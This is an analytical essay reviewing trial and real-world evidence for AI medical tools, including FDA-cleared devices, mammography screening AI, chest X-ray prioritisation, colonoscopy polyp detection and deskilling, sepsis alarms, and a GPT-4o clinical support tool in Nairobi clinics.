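Reviews of trials leave out tools that were never trialled, so Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, started with all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 and looked for trials linked to each one. They found registered trials for 34 devices (2.5%). Twelve of these had results on the trial register, and 12 had a peer-reviewed paper. Only three devices (0.2% of all 1,357) had a trial whose main endpoint was patient-centred, meaning survival, serious illness, hospital admission, quality of life or the ability to manage daily activities. For 28 of the 34, the main endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials.

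These figures depend heavily on the search. The team used a program to collect trial registration numbers from the FDA's public summary pages, then searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for those numbers. They also searched it for device and manufacturer names together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". This method works well for trials that a manufacturer cited to the FDA, but it can easily miss trials that academics ran later or that were listed on a register other than ClinicalTrials.gov.

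The count seems to have missed MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening with more than 100,000 participants. MASAI is on ClinicalTrials.gov, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes its software, Transpara, as FDA-approved. But every counted trial with a known location ran either in the US or in several countries, so MASAI could be included only as the one trial whose location the team could not establish. The count may also have missed EAGLE, because the FDA's summary for Anumana's ECG software relies on a different study. The paper also either overcounts prospective trials or uses the label loosely, since it calls all 34 trials prospective but classifies four as retrospective in its breakdown.

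An independent count found similarly few randomised trials and reports of patient outcomes. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers the FDA's summaries for 691 devices authorised by July 2023. Six summaries reported data from a randomised trial, and three reported patient outcomes. But Lin and colleagues also found peer-reviewed research on 272 of the devices (39%). The 12 papers in the newer count are only those tied to a registered trial, so there may be published research on the other devices too.

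Not every device on the list needs an outcome trial. The list includes whole PET/CT scanners with an AI feature, and nobody would expect a survival trial for each new way of cleaning up an image. The count of three is probably too low, but even 30 would be only about 2% of the devices.

For most authorised devices, then, success in clinical studies means good accuracy on existing data. A hospital deciding whether to buy such a device has no proof that it benefits patients. This fits the view that developers have tested accuracy while buyers want evidence of patient benefit, though it doesn't show that such evidence would persuade them to buy.

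### MASAI and the missing second reader

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in European screening programmes. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI team randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to this double reading or to reading with AI. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. A radiologist still looked at every image, so the tool was assistive in the broad sense.

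*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, in early results, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.0 when they didn't, and AI reduced their reading by 44.2%. False positives did not rise significantly. But finding more cancers isn't always good for patients, because some cancers grow too slowly to ever make them ill.

The main endpoint was interval cancer, meaning cancer found after a clear screen and before the next one, or within two years of the last scheduled screen. If AI helps radiologists catch dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should appear in this period. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from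 0.65 to 1.18.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The margin was 20%, so the upper end of the confidence interval had to stay below 1.20, and it was 1.18. But the interval also includes 1, which would mean no difference. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) states that AI reduces these diagnoses by 12%. This claim is too strong, because the difference is between 82 women and 93 and could easily be chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, correctly describes the reduction as non-significant.

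Screening with AI found a larger share of the cancers (80.5% against 73.8%), a statistically significant difference. Radiologists found 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers evidently would not have surfaced within two years. The next screening round would probably have found many of them, in which case AI brought the diagnosis forward. Others might never have caused harm. Results from later rounds should help to separate these possibilities, but nobody yet knows whether fewer women will die.

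On the evidence so far, a screening programme with two readers could use the software to save radiologists a great deal of time without missing more cancers, which is valuable where radiologists are scarce. A programme with one reader has no second reading to save. In South Korea's single-reading programme, the prospective study AI-STREAM found that AI raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 people screened, so the case for buying the software there depends on the value of finding those extra cancers.

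### LungIMPACT and the queue after the X-ray

In MASAI, sorting the mammograms directly reduced the number of readings. Sorting is less useful when the delay lies elsewhere, as it did in LungIMPACT, an English trial that aimed to diagnose lung cancer sooner by moving suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the reporting queue. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays that GPs had requested at five NHS trusts. On randomly chosen days, the software sent an alert to the worklist when it suspected an abnormality. On the other days it sent none, though staff could still see its marks when they wrote the report.

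The alerts cut the median wait for a report from 47 hours to 34, but the median time to a CT scan, the usual next test, was 53 days in both groups. That median is so long because many of the CT scans were unrelated to the original X-ray, but among scans done within 14 days, the median was also the same in both groups, at eight days. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the alerts and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Times to treatment and the stage of the cancers did not differ significantly either.

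An earlier trial by some of the same researchers suggests that immediate reporting can speed up diagnosis. In *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, radiographers at one London hospital reported some patients' X-rays immediately, without AI. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days, against 63 with standard reporting. Only 49 patients had lung cancer, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Woznitza and colleagues suspect that the alerts in LungIMPACT did not shorten reporting enough to change what happened next, and that hospitals lacked the capacity to report at once and arrange further tests. A saving of 13 hours makes little difference to a process that takes six weeks. The result of LungIMPACT is good evidence for the view that software is a small part of a larger change, because the software worked as intended and patients still waited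 just as long.

LungIMPACT did not compare AI with no AI, so it did not test whether the marks on the image help radiologists notice cancers. Its results do count against paying for the alerts. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* nevertheless announces £20 million to bring chest X-ray AI to every NHS trust in England by 2029, and calls the technology proven. It cites early data in which the average time to analyse the most complex cases fell from eight days to four. LungIMPACT also found faster reports, but not faster diagnosis. Half of England's trusts already have such tools, so here, as with Epic's sepsis alarm, buyers did not wait for a favourable outcome trial.

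### What reSET and EndeavorRx had to beat

Deciding what the comparison group should get is a further difficulty in testing digital therapeutics. Pear's reSET, for people with substance use disorders, grew out of a web-based course. Campbell, Nunes and colleagues tested the course for 12 weeks on 507 people at ten American treatment programmes (*Internet-Delivered Treatment for Substance Abuse*, 2014). Half received the usual counselling. For the other half, the course replaced about two hours of counselling a week, and participants could win prizes for drug-free urine tests and for completing modules.

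In the last four weeks, the odds of abstinence were 1.62 times as high in the group with the course, and fewer people in that group dropped out of treatment. The FDA's decision on reSET relied on an analysis that excluded people whose main problem was opioids. Among the remaining 399, 40.3% of those with the course were abstinent, against 17.6% of the others. Abstinence matters to patients more directly than a detection rate does, so this is a better endpoint than most AI devices can offer. The comparison is weak, however, because the control group had no prizes, and rewards for clean tests are an effective treatment by themselves. An insurer reading the trial could not tell how much of the benefit came from the software.

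*A novel digital intervention for actively reducing severity of paediatric ADHD* (Kollins, DeLoss and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of Akili's EndeavorRx, a video game for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The researchers assigned 348 children aged 8 to 12 to play either EndeavorRx or a word game for about 25 minutes a day, five days a week, over four weeks. Because both groups played a game, the extra attention and the novelty could not easily explain a difference between them.

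The main endpoint was a score on a computerised attention test, which rose by an average of 0.93 points with EndeavorRx and 0.03 with the word game. But parents' and clinicians' ratings of the children's symptoms improved in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Both products passed their trials and won FDA authorisation, and both makers later stopped selling them on prescription. A payer could reasonably have doubted either product based on its trial alone.

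### Better outcomes at too high a price

A trial can measure something as important as death and still leave buyers unconvinced. England's Whole System Demonstrator tested telehealth, in which patients take readings such as weight or blood glucose at home and send them to nurses. Telehealth raises the same questions as health AI about who responds to the data and who pays, although this trial did not test AI. *Effect of telehealth on use of secondary care and mortality* (Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues, 2012) followed 3,230 people with diabetes, heart failure or chronic lung disease from 179 general practices for a year. Some practices offered telehealth and the others offered usual care.

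In the telehealth group 4.6% of patients died, compared with 8.3% in the control group, and the odds of a hospital admission were 18% lower. Nearly halving deaths would be a remarkable effect for remote monitoring by a nurse. Steventon and colleagues were cautious about the admissions result because the gap in emergency admissions was widest at the start, when admissions in the control group rose sharply. They thought the way the sites recruited patients might have contributed. Recruiters could not always be kept from knowing which practices had telehealth, so the two groups may have differed from the beginning. *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services* reported a parallel trial of telecare (automatic monitoring for people with social care needs) and found no clear effect, with 46.8% of telecare participants admitted to hospital compared with 49.2% of controls.

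In *Cost effectiveness of telehealth for patients with long term conditions*, Henderson, Knapp and colleagues found that telehealth added 0.012 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) per patient over the year. One QALY is a year in full health, so the gain was equivalent to about four days in full health. Each QALY gained cost £92,000. At a limit of £30,000 per QALY, the probability that telehealth was cost-effective was 11%.

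The small gain is surprising given the large difference in deaths. One reason may be that the economic analysis used only the 965 patients who had supplied enough information through questionnaires, and this group probably included few of the people who died. Telehealth could therefore be somewhat better value than £92,000 per QALY suggests. Still, neither cutting equipment prices by 80% nor running the service at full capacity made telehealth cheaper than usual care. The cost fell to £12,000 per QALY only when both changes were combined.

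The wrong-pocket problem doesn't explain this result, because Henderson and colleagues added up costs across health and social care, so a saving in one budget would have offset spending in the other. They found too little saving in either. A finance director who saw the full results would have had good reason to hesitate over telehealth, even though anyone who had seen only the figures for deaths and admissions would have expected it to spread quickly.

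### A model alone and a model in use

Many studies of language models in medicine involve no users. Researchers give the model a medical question, score its answer and report that it performs as well as a doctor. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Oxford, tested whether such scores carry over when members of the public use the models. The 1,298 participants, all in Britain, read descriptions of medical situations and were asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult one of three language models, while the control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

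When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and were no better than the control group at this or at choosing the right level of care. Some users left out important symptoms. In other conversations the model mentioned a relevant condition, but the user did not include it in the final answer.

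The participants were healthy people acting out a script, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully. The models, which included GPT-4o, are also long out of date, and a newer one might ask better questions. The exact percentages therefore should not be applied to today's products. But the gap is large enough to make it hard to accept a model's score on its own as evidence of how patients would do using it, and newer models need the same kind of test with people.

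Trained users may do better, but the evidence is not yet encouraging for them either. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a 2025 trial in 16 Kenyan primary care facilities, where 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients using electronic records with or without help from a language model. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool appeared safe, but failures were so rare that even a trial of this size could not establish whether it brought a modest benefit.

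### What the study adds to the product

Some of the benefit in a trial may come from how the study is run rather than from the tool. In LungIMPACT, the software's findings differed from the radiology report for 28,261 X-rays, or 30% of the total. Experienced radiologists and reporting radiographers reviewed 26,505 of these X-rays and found something that needed action in 4,994 (19%). The reviews were a useful safety check but took a lot of work, and a hospital that buys the software has to find staff for them or do without them. Similarly, a clinic with the ECG software has to manage without the follow-up emails used in EAGLE.

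Trials also tend to provide the technology free, so clinicians may willingly use something their clinic would never buy. England's Department of Health funded the Whole System Demonstrator, and patients paid nothing for the service. General practices in the trial didn't have to choose between paying for telehealth and hiring another nurse. MASAI also had public and charitable funding, and its researchers have yet to establish whether the AI is cost-effective.

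Trials often use sites, patients and clinicians that aren't typical. The Department chose its three telehealth areas partly because health and social care there had a record of working together, which many areas lack. The sites approached 15,171 patients and recruited 3,230, or 21%. Some of the others were ineligible rather than unwilling, but the trial provides no evidence about how telehealth would work for any of them. It also excluded people who didn't speak English, because the equipment gave instructions only in English. MASAI's radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Of the 12 cardiovascular trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, 42% excluded pregnant women. These choices can be sensible in a study, but a hospital can't select its patients in the same way.

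Trials also show little about what happens over time. Follow-up in the 54 trials that Ceccarelli and colleagues reviewed lasted from two weeks to a year, so none of them could show whether people were still using a tool two years later. Researchers also freeze the software, as they did in LungIMPACT, because a mid-trial update would make the results hard to interpret, but suppliers keep updating it. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares it with version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%). The update looks like an improvement, but it would also change which women get a second reader, and MASAI did not test the effect of that change.

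### Trials that put ordinary conditions back

Pragmatic trials preserve, to varying degrees, the everyday conditions that other studies remove. The Whole System Demonstrator was pragmatic but asked each patient for consent, which is partly why so few of those approached took part. LungIMPACT randomised days rather than people and did not seek individual consent. Notices in the X-ray departments explained how to opt out, and one person did. LungIMPACT's results therefore apply to almost everyone whose GP sent them for an X-ray at those hospitals. However, this design meant the researchers could not easily withhold AI altogether, so they tested only the alerts.

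Even a very pragmatic trial mostly measures what happens to patients, so a disappointing result may not show whether the tool failed or staff never used it properly. Hybrid effectiveness-implementation trials study both the tool's effect on patients and how staff use it. *Effectiveness-implementation Hybrid Designs* (Curran, Bauer and colleagues, 2012) divides these trials into three types according to which question takes priority.

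| Type | Main question | What it could look like for the ECG software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the tool help patients? Researchers also record how staff use it | EAGLE with the later interviews of clinicians |
| 2 | Does the tool help, and does a particular way of introducing it work? | Compare the software with usual care, while testing a training programme for clinics |
| 3 | Which way of introducing it works best? Researchers also record patients' health | Give every clinic the software, then randomly assign half to email alerts and half to alerts inside the patient record |

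A Type 3 trial suits a tool whose benefit is already fairly certain, because there is little point in studying how best to introduce something that doesn't work. For the ECG software, the main endpoint could be the share of flagged patients who get an ultrasound, which was about half in EAGLE. If alerts inside the record raised that share to 70%, a hospital could use that finding straight away. For LungIMPACT, a hybrid trial might have tested the researchers' explanation for the result by comparing alerts alone with alerts plus reserved CT appointments.

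Hybrid trials still take place in hospitals that agreed to join, and research money usually pays for the tool. They can measure how many individual clinicians adopt the tool and how many patients it reaches, but they provide much less evidence about whether a hospital would pay the full price. To find out whether use continues, researchers have to keep collecting data after the grant ends, when the staff who would normally do this have often moved to another project.

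## What happens to the benefit in routine care

Researchers have tested whether benefits outlast trials by following the same tool, or the same kind of tool, into ordinary clinics, most thoroughly for software that looks for polyps during a colonoscopy. The benefit of that software shrank in routine use, at least for experienced doctors. The benefit of AI held up fairly well in German breast screening, and a smaller benefit remained in English heart clinics. One sepsis alarm missed most cases, while the introduction of two others was associated with fewer deaths. In Nairobi, a language model improved clinicians' notes but had no clear effect on their patients.

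### Colonoscopy in trials and in ordinary clinics

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* reports that doctors miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice, and a higher share of flat or very small ones. Computer-aided detection is meant to reduce that share. Developers train a neural network on colonoscopy images and videos in which people have marked the polyps. The network then analyses the live video and highlights anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor decides whether it is one and whether to remove it.

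The usual measure of success is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It is a surrogate endpoint, but a reasonable one, because patients of doctors with high rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* reports a 2024 meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials, in which the software raised the rate from 36.7% to 44.7%, or one more patient with an adenoma for every 12 or 13 examined. The gain was much smaller for advanced growths, which are already cancerous or the most likely to become so. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, doctors found these in 12.7% of patients with the software and 11.5% without it, or one more patient for every 83 examined.

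Results from ordinary use are less encouraging. *Lack of Effectiveness of Computer Aided Detection for Colorectal Neoplasia* pooled eight nonrandomized studies, covering 9,782 patients, that compared colonoscopies with and without the software. The pooled results showed no improvement in detection. However, results varied widely between studies, and the reviewers rated the certainty of every result as very low, so this is weak evidence that the software has no effect.

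Randomised trials in everyday settings are a better test. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reports a trial at seven European and Canadian hospitals, with experienced endoscopists and a normal mix of patients. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* tested a different product at five outpatient centres. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway before, during and after a period with the software. It counted colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

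| Study | Endoscopists | Detection without AI | Detection with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 trials pooled in *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* | Varied | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* | Experienced | 37.7% | 38.4% |
| *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* | Ten, each with over 10 years' experience | 32.9% | 34.5% |
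| Pedersen and colleagues | Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% |

Experienced doctors gained little or nothing in these three studies, while less experienced ones gained about as much as expected from the pooled trials. But the hospital trial analysed only 497 patients. A rough calculation from its figures puts the effect of AI between about 8 percentage points worse and 9 points better, so the trial can't rule out the pooled gain of 8 points. The private-practice trial, with 914 patients, only just rules it out.

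Other trials had mixed results. Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, report a 12.5% rise in adenoma detection at several centres, although they didn't assign patients fully at random. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, tested the software on 1,356 people at centres where detection was already high. Colonoscopy with the software was no worse than ordinary colonoscopy, but detection rose significantly only among people whose stool test had been positive. Most of the extra adenomas were tiny, and under American guidelines finding them meant more frequent follow-up colonoscopies.

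The benefit also depends on the product. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 randomised trials and found relative gains from 15% for GI Genius, the product used in Norway, to 26% for ENDO-AID. Some of the remaining gap between trials and routine care may come from endoscopists' behaviour, because they can see whether the software is on and may look harder when it is on in a trial. In routine care, some doctors will presumably ignore the software. MDedge quotes the investigators behind the meta-analysis of non-randomised studies, who wrote that doctors in ordinary practice are under less pressure to show a benefit and can use the software as they like.

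Guideline panels have read the evidence differently. In 2025, the American Gastroenterological Association's panel made no recommendation for or against routine use because it was so uncertain about the outcomes that matter to patients. A panel convened by the BMJ that year made a weak recommendation against it. Both weighed a possible small reduction in cancer, which nobody has yet measured directly, against many more follow-up examinations. A clinic's decision to wait for better evidence is consistent with both panels' positions.

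### Detection rates once the AI is off

The most discussed study of colonoscopy AI, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), examined colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced the AI software ENDO-AID in late 2021. They were taking part in a trial called ACCEPT, in which the software switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

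In the three months before the AI software arrived, the endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of patients on days without AI, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and in 25.3% on days with AI.

If AI caused the fall in detection, there is also reason to doubt some of the trial results. Anyone comparing days with and without the software would have concluded that it raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, even though both rates were lower than before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that part of the gain in published trials may have arisen this way, because the doctors in the control group had also become used to AI.

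However, Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see people on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The patients in the second period may have been different, and the doctors may have been more rushed. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Rushing would have lowered detection on both kinds of day, which fits the figures well.

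Age can't explain much of the fall. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. The share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points for age alone to lower the overall rate by six points, but the median age fell only from 62 to 59. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found lower odds of detection after AI was introduced. They could not fully adjust for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for more than a third of patients.

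"Loss of skill" is also a doubtful description. These doctors had been out of medical school for nearly 28 years on average, and a few months with new software seems a short time to lose the ability to find polyps. Budzyń and colleagues propose that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less attentive without it. That would still be a problem for patients, but a clinic might be able to correct it faster than lost skill.

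Two other studies found no decline. In one, from Norway, Pedersen and colleagues took the software away again after each endoscopist had used it for a while. The experienced doctors then found polyps in 27.2% of patients, compared with 28.3% before they had ever used it, and the less experienced doctors also did no worse than at the start. The confidence interval for the experienced group rules out a fall as large as the Polish one. But the two results may be less contradictory than they look, because the Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 mm and the Polish doctors may have been missing mainly small ones, since they found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before.

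The other study, by Okumura and colleagues, covered three years and more than 4,700 colonoscopies at a single centre. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that doctors whose detection rate was already good improved even in examinations without AI, and that weaker doctors did not get worse. The study team included developers of the software, which is a reason for some caution.

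The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is thin. Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters about it. In one of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the software off. The advice is sensible even if the Polish result is wrong, because any software will sometimes be unavailable.

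### Comparisons without random assignment

A before-and-after study mixes the tool's effect with the effects of everything else that changed at the same time, and collecting more data doesn't separate them. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* reports an analysis of more than 3 million colonoscopy encounters. Adenoma detection was higher, and cancers between examinations were rarer, in 2022–2025 than in 2015–2019. The analysts matched more than 1.5 million patients in each period. But they defined the groups by date, so the results could have differed even if no hospital had bought the software, because training, equipment and screening policy can all change over ten years. Patients examined in 2025 have also had less time for a missed cancer to appear, which makes the later period look better unless the analysis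 allows for it.

Hospitals often buy a tool because something has gone wrong. If a hospital installs a sepsis alarm after a year with unusually many deaths, the next year will probably be better even if the alarm does nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It may have worked in the opposite direction in the Polish study, since detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest.

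Comparing patients from the same period avoids these problems, but the patients who got the tool may differ from those who didn't. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* matched patients at one hospital who had colonoscopies with and without AI at around the same time. Trainees found adenomas in 51.5% of examinations with AI and 27.2% without. But they used AI in only 33 examinations, and somebody had a reason for using it in those 33. Researchers can match patients by age or symptoms, which are in the record, but not by a supervisor's hunch that a patient is likely to have polyps. This bias can also make a useful tool look useless if doctors save it for their hardest cases.

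### Three sepsis alarms

Epic's first sepsis alarm is the best-known case of a benefit that disappeared outside the developer's tests. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) summarises a study in which independent researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays at a large academic health system. They reported an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

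The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.0. At 0.63, the model ranked such pairs wrongly more than a third of the time. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the alarm goes off, and it depends on the score at which the hospital sets the alarm. At the setting the researchers examined, sensitivity was 33%.

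Two other alarms have much better reputations. TREWS, developed at Johns Hopkins University, monitored about 590,000 patients at five hospitals. The 2022 study of its effects focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower, or about 19% in relative terms, after adjustment for how ill the patients were. COMPOSER, the San Diego algorithm that the Tony Blair Institute cites, ran in two emergency departments. Its developers reported in 2024 that the death rate among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, or 17% in relative terms.

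The three studies measured different things, so their results don't show that Epic's model was bad and the others good. The validation of Epic's model tested how well its scores identified patients with sepsis, not whether the alerts changed treatment. The other two studies measured deaths but did not randomize patients. The TREWS study had no group without the alarm. It compared patients whose alerts got a quick response with patients whose alerts didn't. A ward with enough staff to answer alerts quickly probably gives antibiotics quickly too, and the researchers could adjust for the patients' condition but hardly for how busy the ward was.

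The COMPOSER study compared about five months with the alarm to nearly two years before it. The earlier period included several waves of COVID-19, which could have affected both patients and staff. The researchers used the earlier data to estimate how many deaths to expect without the alarm, but that estimate is reliable only if nothing else changed.

The alarms also fitted into clinical work differently. TREWS prompted clinicians to open the alert and confirm or dismiss the suspicion of sepsis, which recorded whether anyone had looked at it. COMPOSER alerted the nurse, and it made no prediction when a patient's data differed too much from its training data. In San Diego, more patients with sepsis received the recommended set of treatments after the alarm came into use. This makes it more believable that the alarm reduced deaths, because it can save lives only by changing treatment.

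The 2026 study of Epic's second version also measured accuracy rather than deaths. A hospital choosing between these products would want a trial that randomly assigns wards to have the alarm or not, then compares deaths. The existing studies make it likely that a well-run sepsis alarm can help, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

### Mammography in Germany and heart scans in England

PRAIM, a German study published in 2025, provides a good example of a benefit that continued in routine use. It covered 463,094 women at 12 sites in the national breast screening programme. For each examination, the radiologists could choose whether to use a viewer with AI. The software marked some examinations as normal. If a radiologist was about to pass an examination that the software had rated highly suspicious, it prompted them to look again.

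At the German sites, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and they did not call back more women for further tests. After adjustment, the detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The relative gain was 29% in the Swedish MASAI trial, but the software was different and the German sites kept two readers for every woman.

PRAIM let radiologists choose when to use AI, so its results reflect how busy professionals use it in practice, which few trials can show. But the radiologists may have used the AI more often for easy examinations, or on days when they had more time. The researchers adjusted for who read the mammogram and for the software's suspicion rating, which should remove much of this bias. As in MASAI's early results, the endpoint was cancers found at screening, so PRAIM can't show whether AI helps women live longer.

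A CT scan of the coronary arteries shows where they are narrow but not always whether the narrowing restricts blood flow. To find out, doctors may order an invasive angiogram, which involves threading a tube into the arteries. Software called FFR-CT estimates the flow from the existing scan, so some patients can avoid the procedure. The NHS in England paid for the software nationally, and a study published in 2025 followed 90,553 patients who had CT scans at 27 hospitals. Only 7,863 of them had the FFR-CT analysis.

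The researchers compared all patients scanned while their hospital had the software with all those scanned while it didn't, whether or not their scans were sent for analysis. This avoids bias from doctors choosing which patients' scans to analyse. When the software was available, invasive angiograms were about 7% less frequent after adjustment, and deaths were no more frequent. Patients also needed fewer other heart tests. FORECAST, an earlier British randomised trial with 1,400 patients, had found about 22% fewer invasive angiograms but no significant cost saving. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because FORECAST compared a complete plan of testing with usual care. Still, one would expect a smaller average effect when fewer than one in ten patients get the analysis.

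In both countries the tool was added to an existing service. German radiologists were already reading the mammograms, and English cardiologists already had the scan and a clear decision to make about the next test. This supports the "larger change" explanation, though it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison would be. The English case also fits the payment explanation, since the NHS covered the cost and hospitals did not have to pay from their own budgets.

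### A language model in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship and often have no specialist to ask. In February 2024, Penda gave the officers a tool called AI Consult, which sent their notes to a language model for comment when they pressed a button. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

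Penda therefore rebuilt the tool to run automatically. In the new version, GPT-4o checks the notes whenever the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis, and moves on. A green tick means it has found no problem. A yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up warns of a serious problem, and the clinician has to acknowledge the warning before continuing but doesn't have to follow it.

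Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) evaluated this version in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Most of the team came from Penda and OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o and paid for the study. Penda randomly assigned half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to have the tool. Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it saw nearly 40,000 patients. For the clinicians without it, the software ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits for errors, without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

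In the first month, clinicians with the tool had training but no further encouragement. They left almost as many serious ("red") warnings unresolved as colleagues who couldn't see the warnings. On 1 March, Penda began what it calls active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others, managers tracked how often each clinician left a red warning unresolved, and clinicians learned how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

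| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction during active deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (not significant) | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% (not significant) | 12.7% |

These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, the tool prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits during active deployment. Together with the 12.7% relative reduction, this implies that the panel found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI, and that many errors remained with AI too.

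The effect on treatment roughly tripled in the table, but encouragement probably explains only part of that increase. During the first month, Penda also rewrote some of the model's instructions and fixed a fault that had slowed its responses. Clinicians were getting used to the tool as well. The confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, and the effect on ordering tests didn't grow. To isolate the effect of coaching, Penda would have had to coach only some of the clinicians with the tool and compare them with the rest over the same weeks. Still, unresolved warnings fell sharply after coaching began, which fits the view that training and management matter as much as the model.

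The panel's ratings may also partly reflect documentation rather than care, because the panel rated the written record and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes. The biggest improvement was in history-taking, where a clinician who asked the right question but didn't write down the answer looks the same as one who never asked. Pairs of doctors rating the same visit agreed only moderately about whether there was an error. The tool also seemed to lengthen visits, which lasted a median of 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 without it.

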